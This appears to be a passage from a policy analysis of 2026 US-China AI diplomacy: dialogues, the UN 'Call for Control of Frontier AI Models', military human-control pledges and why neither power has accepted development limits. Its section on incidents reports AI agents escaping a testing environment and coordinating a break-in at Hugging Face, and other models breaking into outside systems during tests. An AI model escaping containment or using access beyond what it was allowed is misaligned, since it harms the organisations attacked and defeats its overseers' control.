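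American allies could in theory threaten to withhold chips and chip-making machines. Belfield considers a version in which the allies pool their chip industries, researchers and energy in an AI project without the United States. He thinks the possibility of such a project might give them some bargaining power, but he doubts that the East Asian allies could risk losing American protection.

Restraint by China is the most valuable thing anyone could offer the United States, but its value would depend on how well American inspectors could check it. China might therefore do more to win American consent by opening its data centres to inspectors than by offering money or trade, although it would then have to accept much of the exposure that makes a treaty burdensome for it.

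## The diplomacy of 2026: what the leading states have and have not accepted

By the end of November 2026, the United States and China had agreed to keep talking about AI, to warn each other of serious incidents and, by the American account, to keep humans involved in major military decisions. Neither appears to have accepted any limit on frontier development. Their leaders' public statements are the most direct evidence of how each government judges its compliance costs, though a government may exaggerate those costs if it expects to bargain or hide them if it wants credit for caution.

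### From Beijing to the first talks

Donald Trump's state visit to Beijing in May was the first by an American president in nine years (Fudan University, 2026). China's foreign ministry said afterwards that he and Xi Jinping had agreed to hold a government dialogue on AI, the South China Morning Post reported. They signed nothing on the subject, according to Stan's *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two* (2026). In a memo, the White House had accused Chinese entities of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal frontier AI from American companies (Axios, *Trump aims to defy gravity with Beijing friendship summit*, 2026). A government that believes this will see foreign inspectors in its data centres as another opportunity for theft.

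The US-China dialogue on AI began on 20 September, alongside trade talks between Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng. China's state news agency, Xinhua, described the exchanges as candid and constructive in *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). Roytburg (2026), in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, called this the two countries' first AI dialogue, although their officials had discussed AI risks in Geneva in May 2024.

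### The declaration of 21 September

The next day, at the United Nations in New York, the president of Finland and the prime minister of Norway launched *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), published by the President of the Republic of Finland. Twenty-two leaders signed it, representing 20 countries and the European Commission. (Finland's president and prime minister both signed.)

The declaration calls on companies to adopt safety protocols, with mandatory testing before release and independent evaluation. It calls on governments to coordinate their standards and share reports of serious incidents. It also asks UN members to "explore creating" an institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when AI systems cross certain capability thresholds.

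This last idea resembles the conditional treaty described earlier, in which test results trigger the next duty, but the declaration is not binding, creates no agency and sets no thresholds, according to Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models*. The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control* reports that the declaration also does not ask for a slowdown. Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, said he signed because the risks cross borders and safeguards therefore need international cooperation.

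UN Secretary-General António Guterres welcomed the declaration and a brief by the UN's scientific panel on AI about the loss of human control (WAM, *Guterres welcomes global call to control frontier AI models*, 2026). Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for stricter control of AI, also welcomed the call but said the urgency of the situation required practical solutions (*Statement*, 2026).

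The United States, China, Britain and France did not sign at the launch. None of the 20 countries that signed is home to a leading frontier developer, so they were mostly asking for restraint from companies based elsewhere. Their signatures are weak evidence of whether a state with high compliance costs would consent.

### The summit in Washington

Before meeting Xi at the White House on 24 September, Trump said he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China's position was the same. He expected no move towards guardrails, according to Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026), which quotes Bloomberg. Xi took a different tone in Washington, saying the technology must develop under human control.

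On 25 September, the White House announced that the United States and China would set up a channel for alerting each other to AI incidents. It also announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that would meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). The Trump administration uses "super intelligence", or SI, for AI of every kind.

The trade results were more specific. China would import at least 10 million tonnes of American coal in 2027 and 2028, and each country would lower tariffs on $30 billion of the other's goods, according to ChinaTechNews' *China, US to open AI 'comm channel'* (2026).

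### Shenzhen

In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said that the AI dialogue should guard against shared risks and prevent misunderstandings. ChinaTechNews' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported that he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. It is unclear whether officials held the round of the dialogue due by November separately from the leaders' next meeting. By contrast, the Chinese Commerce Ministry announced that a new joint Board of Trade had met by video on 13 November, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

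On 16 November, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips in overseas data centres where Chinese companies rent computing power. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reported that Bessent supported the change. It makes offering China rented compute in return for restraint much harder for now, though Washington could relax the rule in a later bargain.

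Trump and Xi met three days later at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit in Shenzhen. Xi said the two countries should coordinate to guard against AI's security risks and keep AI under human control, according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). The same day, Trump told the other APEC leaders that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, as ABP Live's *APEC Summit* reported.

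Back in Washington on 20 November, Trump said he and Xi would "do some joint guardrails". He gave no details, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). Bessent said the two presidents had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, and that AI should not launch major military actions on its own.

VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* found that the military pledge did not appear in any written statement after the talks. Xinhua's report of the meeting mentions neither the pledge nor the guardrails, so the evidence for both is mainly what American officials said.

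Trump may see no contradiction between his two positions. He rejects rules written by an international body, but he might accept rules that he and Xi write themselves. If so, the United States would be more likely to join an arrangement that gives it a veto, as MIRI's November draft does, than the UN-backed institution in the declaration.

### The reasons each government gives

| Speaker | Stated position | Cost or concern |
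|---|---|---|
| Trump | "Whoever wins SI wins" | Strategic position |
| Trump | No regulation that would destroy "trillions of dollars of value" | Revenue and investment |
| Bessent | American laboratories must stay at the frontier to defend against Chinese models | Strategic position |
| David Sacks, Trump's adviser | The United States cannot verify what China does | Secret cheating |
| Xi | AI must remain under human control | None named |
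| Xi | Countries should keep technology development open | Access to technology |

*Bessent* (Frudd, 2026) reports both of Trump's remarks. He made the second to Fox News while saying that he and Xi both wanted "moderate" regulation. So he does not object in principle to all regulation, but a compute ceiling or a halt would threaten the investment he wants to protect.

Sacks's objection is different because it concerns the deterrence condition, so better inspections could resolve it. They could not resolve an objection about strategic position, since a government that expects to win the race would have to give up its lead under a treaty even if China complied perfectly. If Trump means what he says, solving verification would remove only one of two obstacles to American consent.

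Chinese leaders have said much less about what they would lose by accepting limits. Salib argues that China will not accept permanent second place, and Chatham House judges that China cannot let outsiders see its models, but these are analysts' inferences. So is most Western reporting about chips. HeadTopics' *APEC serves as a backdrop for big power politics*, a copy of an Associated Press story, calls American chip controls a "perennial sore point" for Beijing. It also reports that Xi appealed to APEC leaders to keep technology development open. His appeal was probably aimed partly at those controls, but he did not offer to accept limits in return for chips.

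It is also unclear how much China would value such an offer. Bessent said that Chinese companies had ordered few of Nvidia's H200 chips, the most advanced they may buy, because China was trying to build its own chip industry. He has an interest in making export controls look harmless, but Stan had reported in September that licensed chips were not moving. If Beijing is discouraging purchases to protect its own chipmakers, access to second-tier chips would be a poor side payment. Trump said on 20 November that he wanted to sell China only "older chips", and that he would accept selling none.

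Xi can easily express support for human control while Washington resists binding rules, because nobody is asking him to open a data centre to inspectors. His statements are equally consistent with a real willingness to accept limits and with a wish to look more responsible than the United States without accepting any.

### Cheap, reversible and revealing little

Each measure the two governments have accepted requires very little of them. An incident channel needs a few officials and a secure line. Each government decides which incidents are serious enough to report, so it can keep quiet about a failure that would embarrass it or expose a secret project. Officials can compare testing methods without giving anyone access to a model.

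Either side can also stop communicating at any time. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. An AI incident channel could fail in the same way during a crisis, when it would be most useful.

The military pledge could become more demanding, because armies may gain speed by letting AI act without waiting for a person. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, quoted by VOA, says China's military has sought to use AI to decide faster than its adversaries. The Pentagon is also expanding its use of AI, and in September Secretary of War Pete Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command. Neither government has explained how the pledge would work or how anyone would monitor it, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. Until they define a "major"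 military action and how much human involvement is enough, both armies can probably continue as planned.

None of these measures restricts training, research or chip purchases. Bessent said the military pledge had "nothing to do with competition".

### A first phase or a substitute?

Optimists can point to the change in Trump's language, from expecting no guardrails in September to announcing some by late November. The leaders met three times in seven months and planned to meet again in December at the G20 summit in Miami, so officials have had repeated deadlines. The technical exchanges could also prepare for a treaty, because two governments must agree on how to measure capability before they can set a threshold for it.

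There is some precedent for this. Washington and Moscow agreed to set up a hotline in June 1963, and less than two months later they signed a treaty banning nuclear tests everywhere except underground. But they had been negotiating a test ban since 1958, so the hotline was at most a small part of the reason they signed.

George Chen of The Asia Group, a consultancy, told The Straits Times that the two sides might start with relatively easy subjects to show results and build trust. He was talking about agriculture, which he contrasted with AI and chip controls, subjects he considered contentious. His remark supports starting with easy steps, but it also suggests that progress on other subjects may displace progress on AI.

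Those who see the measures as a substitute can argue that such measures let both governments claim to be managing the danger while development continues. The earlier US-China talks support this view. After the 2024 Geneva meeting, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. In the two years since, the two countries have widened that pledge to other military decisions, but neither has placed limits on its AI developers. The research on environmental treaties discussed earlier also gives little reason to expect weak commitments to deepen on their own.

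An invented calculation shows why the measures so far don't settle the question. Suppose an observer thinks there is a 30% chance that a government would accept binding limits. A willing government would agree to an incident channel 95% of the time. An unwilling one would agree 80% of the time, because the channel is cheap and makes it look responsible. After the government agrees to a channel, the chance that it is willing is

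(0.3 × 0.95) ÷ (0.3 × 0.95 + 0.7 × 0.8) ≈ 34%.

Now suppose the government lets foreign inspectors into a large data centre, which a willing government would do 60% of the time and an unwilling one only 5%. The chance becomes

(0.3 × 0.6) ÷ (0.3 × 0.6 + 0.7 × 0.05) ≈ 84%.

The agreements of 2026 are closer to the first case. They fall short even of the opening stage in MIRI's phased plan, which includes chip tracking. A requirement that states notify each other of large training runs would be much stronger evidence of a first phase, since each side would have to reveal something it would rather hide.

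### Incidents and calls to slow down

Security incidents disclosed in 2026 might have made a treaty look more worthwhile to governments, because they are evidence that developers cannot always control the systems they already have. In July, OpenAI's AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks on their own, escaped a testing environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and software. Nearly 700 agents coordinated the attack, according to AFP's *Nearly 700 AI agents coordinated Hugging Face attack says report* (2026). Anthropic and Meta also disclosed that their models had broken into other organisations' systems during tests.

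Then, in September, Anthropic's Dario Amodei, OpenAI's Sam Altman and xAI's Elon Musk supported slowing the pace of AI development. Their support could make limits politically easier to impose, since governments usually expect the regulated industry to fight them. But their support was conditional. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei proposed placing outside evaluators in AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry and cooperating globally. Anthropic committed on its own only to the evaluators, which Altman promised to match. A company that slowed down alone would lose ground to its competitors, as a state would.

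Both developments influenced the September declaration, which mentions AI systems gaining "unauthorized access to real-world systems" and warnings from scientists and executives. Its signatories, though, had little to lose by agreeing. China's public position seems unchanged, since Xi stressed human control in both September and November.

Trump rejected guardrails in late September, after the incidents and less than two weeks after Amodei's essay, so neither persuaded him at first. They may have contributed to his later shift. When he announced the guardrails, he said of super intelligence that "it may be too super". But KJZZ also reports that he was under pressure from growing technology outages, which had led him to replace the White House's cyber director, and that midterm voters in both parties had opposed unrestricted growth in data centres. There is no clear evidence that any one of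 these factors changed his mind, and he has still not accepted a limit on development.

Fear of dangerous AI can strengthen the case for racing. Bessent told CNBC that any AI-based attack came from Chinese models, and that the best defence was for American laboratories to stay at the frontier. The Hugging Face attack came from an American company's agents, so his claim is wrong as a general statement. But a government that blames its rival for the danger will expect to lose more from restraint, because the treaty would weaken what it considers its best protection.

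Some Americans draw the opposite conclusion. Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, warned in an essay published on 22 November that humanity could lose control of superintelligence. Representative Yassamin Ansari, a Democrat, shared the essay and called on Congress to pause advanced AI development and ban artificial superintelligence. Opinion in Congress matters because a treaty could need the Senate's approval, though one member's appeal does not change American policy.

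### What the signatories could offer or withhold

The declaration contains no threats or offers of payment, so how its signatories could influence the United States and China has to be inferred from their resources.

The Netherlands has the most obvious leverage, because it controls exports of ASML's chip-making machines. Refusing to export new machines would slow the growth of compute, but existing factories could keep producing chips. Some of ASML's key parts come from the United States, which could stop supplying them in response. Taiwan, Japan and South Korea did not sign, so the group cannot control the rest of the chip supply.

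The European Commission could press for stricter independent testing of models sold in the EU. This would affect companies' revenue without requiring their home governments' consent. But EU members would have to support new legislation, and the Commission's signature does not commit France. Washington might also retaliate, as it did over the minimum tax.

Several signatories, including the United Arab Emirates, Singapore, Canada and Norway, could refuse to host unregulated data centres. Their refusal would matter mainly once companies faced limits at home. The UAE depends on American chips, so it could hardly threaten Washington. Trump has said that he won't let American companies build data centres abroad, and has announced penalties for those that try. If he carries this out, host countries will have far fewer American data centres to refuse.

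The signatories may be more useful as neutral monitors than as a source of pressure. They could pay for a testing body, train inspectors and develop ways to confirm compliance without revealing trade or military secrets. This work could begin before either leading state had agreed to limits, and it would address both Sacks's doubts about verification and part of China's fear of exposure.

China would have to trust the monitors, though, and 11 of the 20 countries belong to NATO. A body that relied more on Singapore, Kazakhstan, Kenya and South Africa might be easier for Beijing to accept, but those countries would first have to build much of the expertise.
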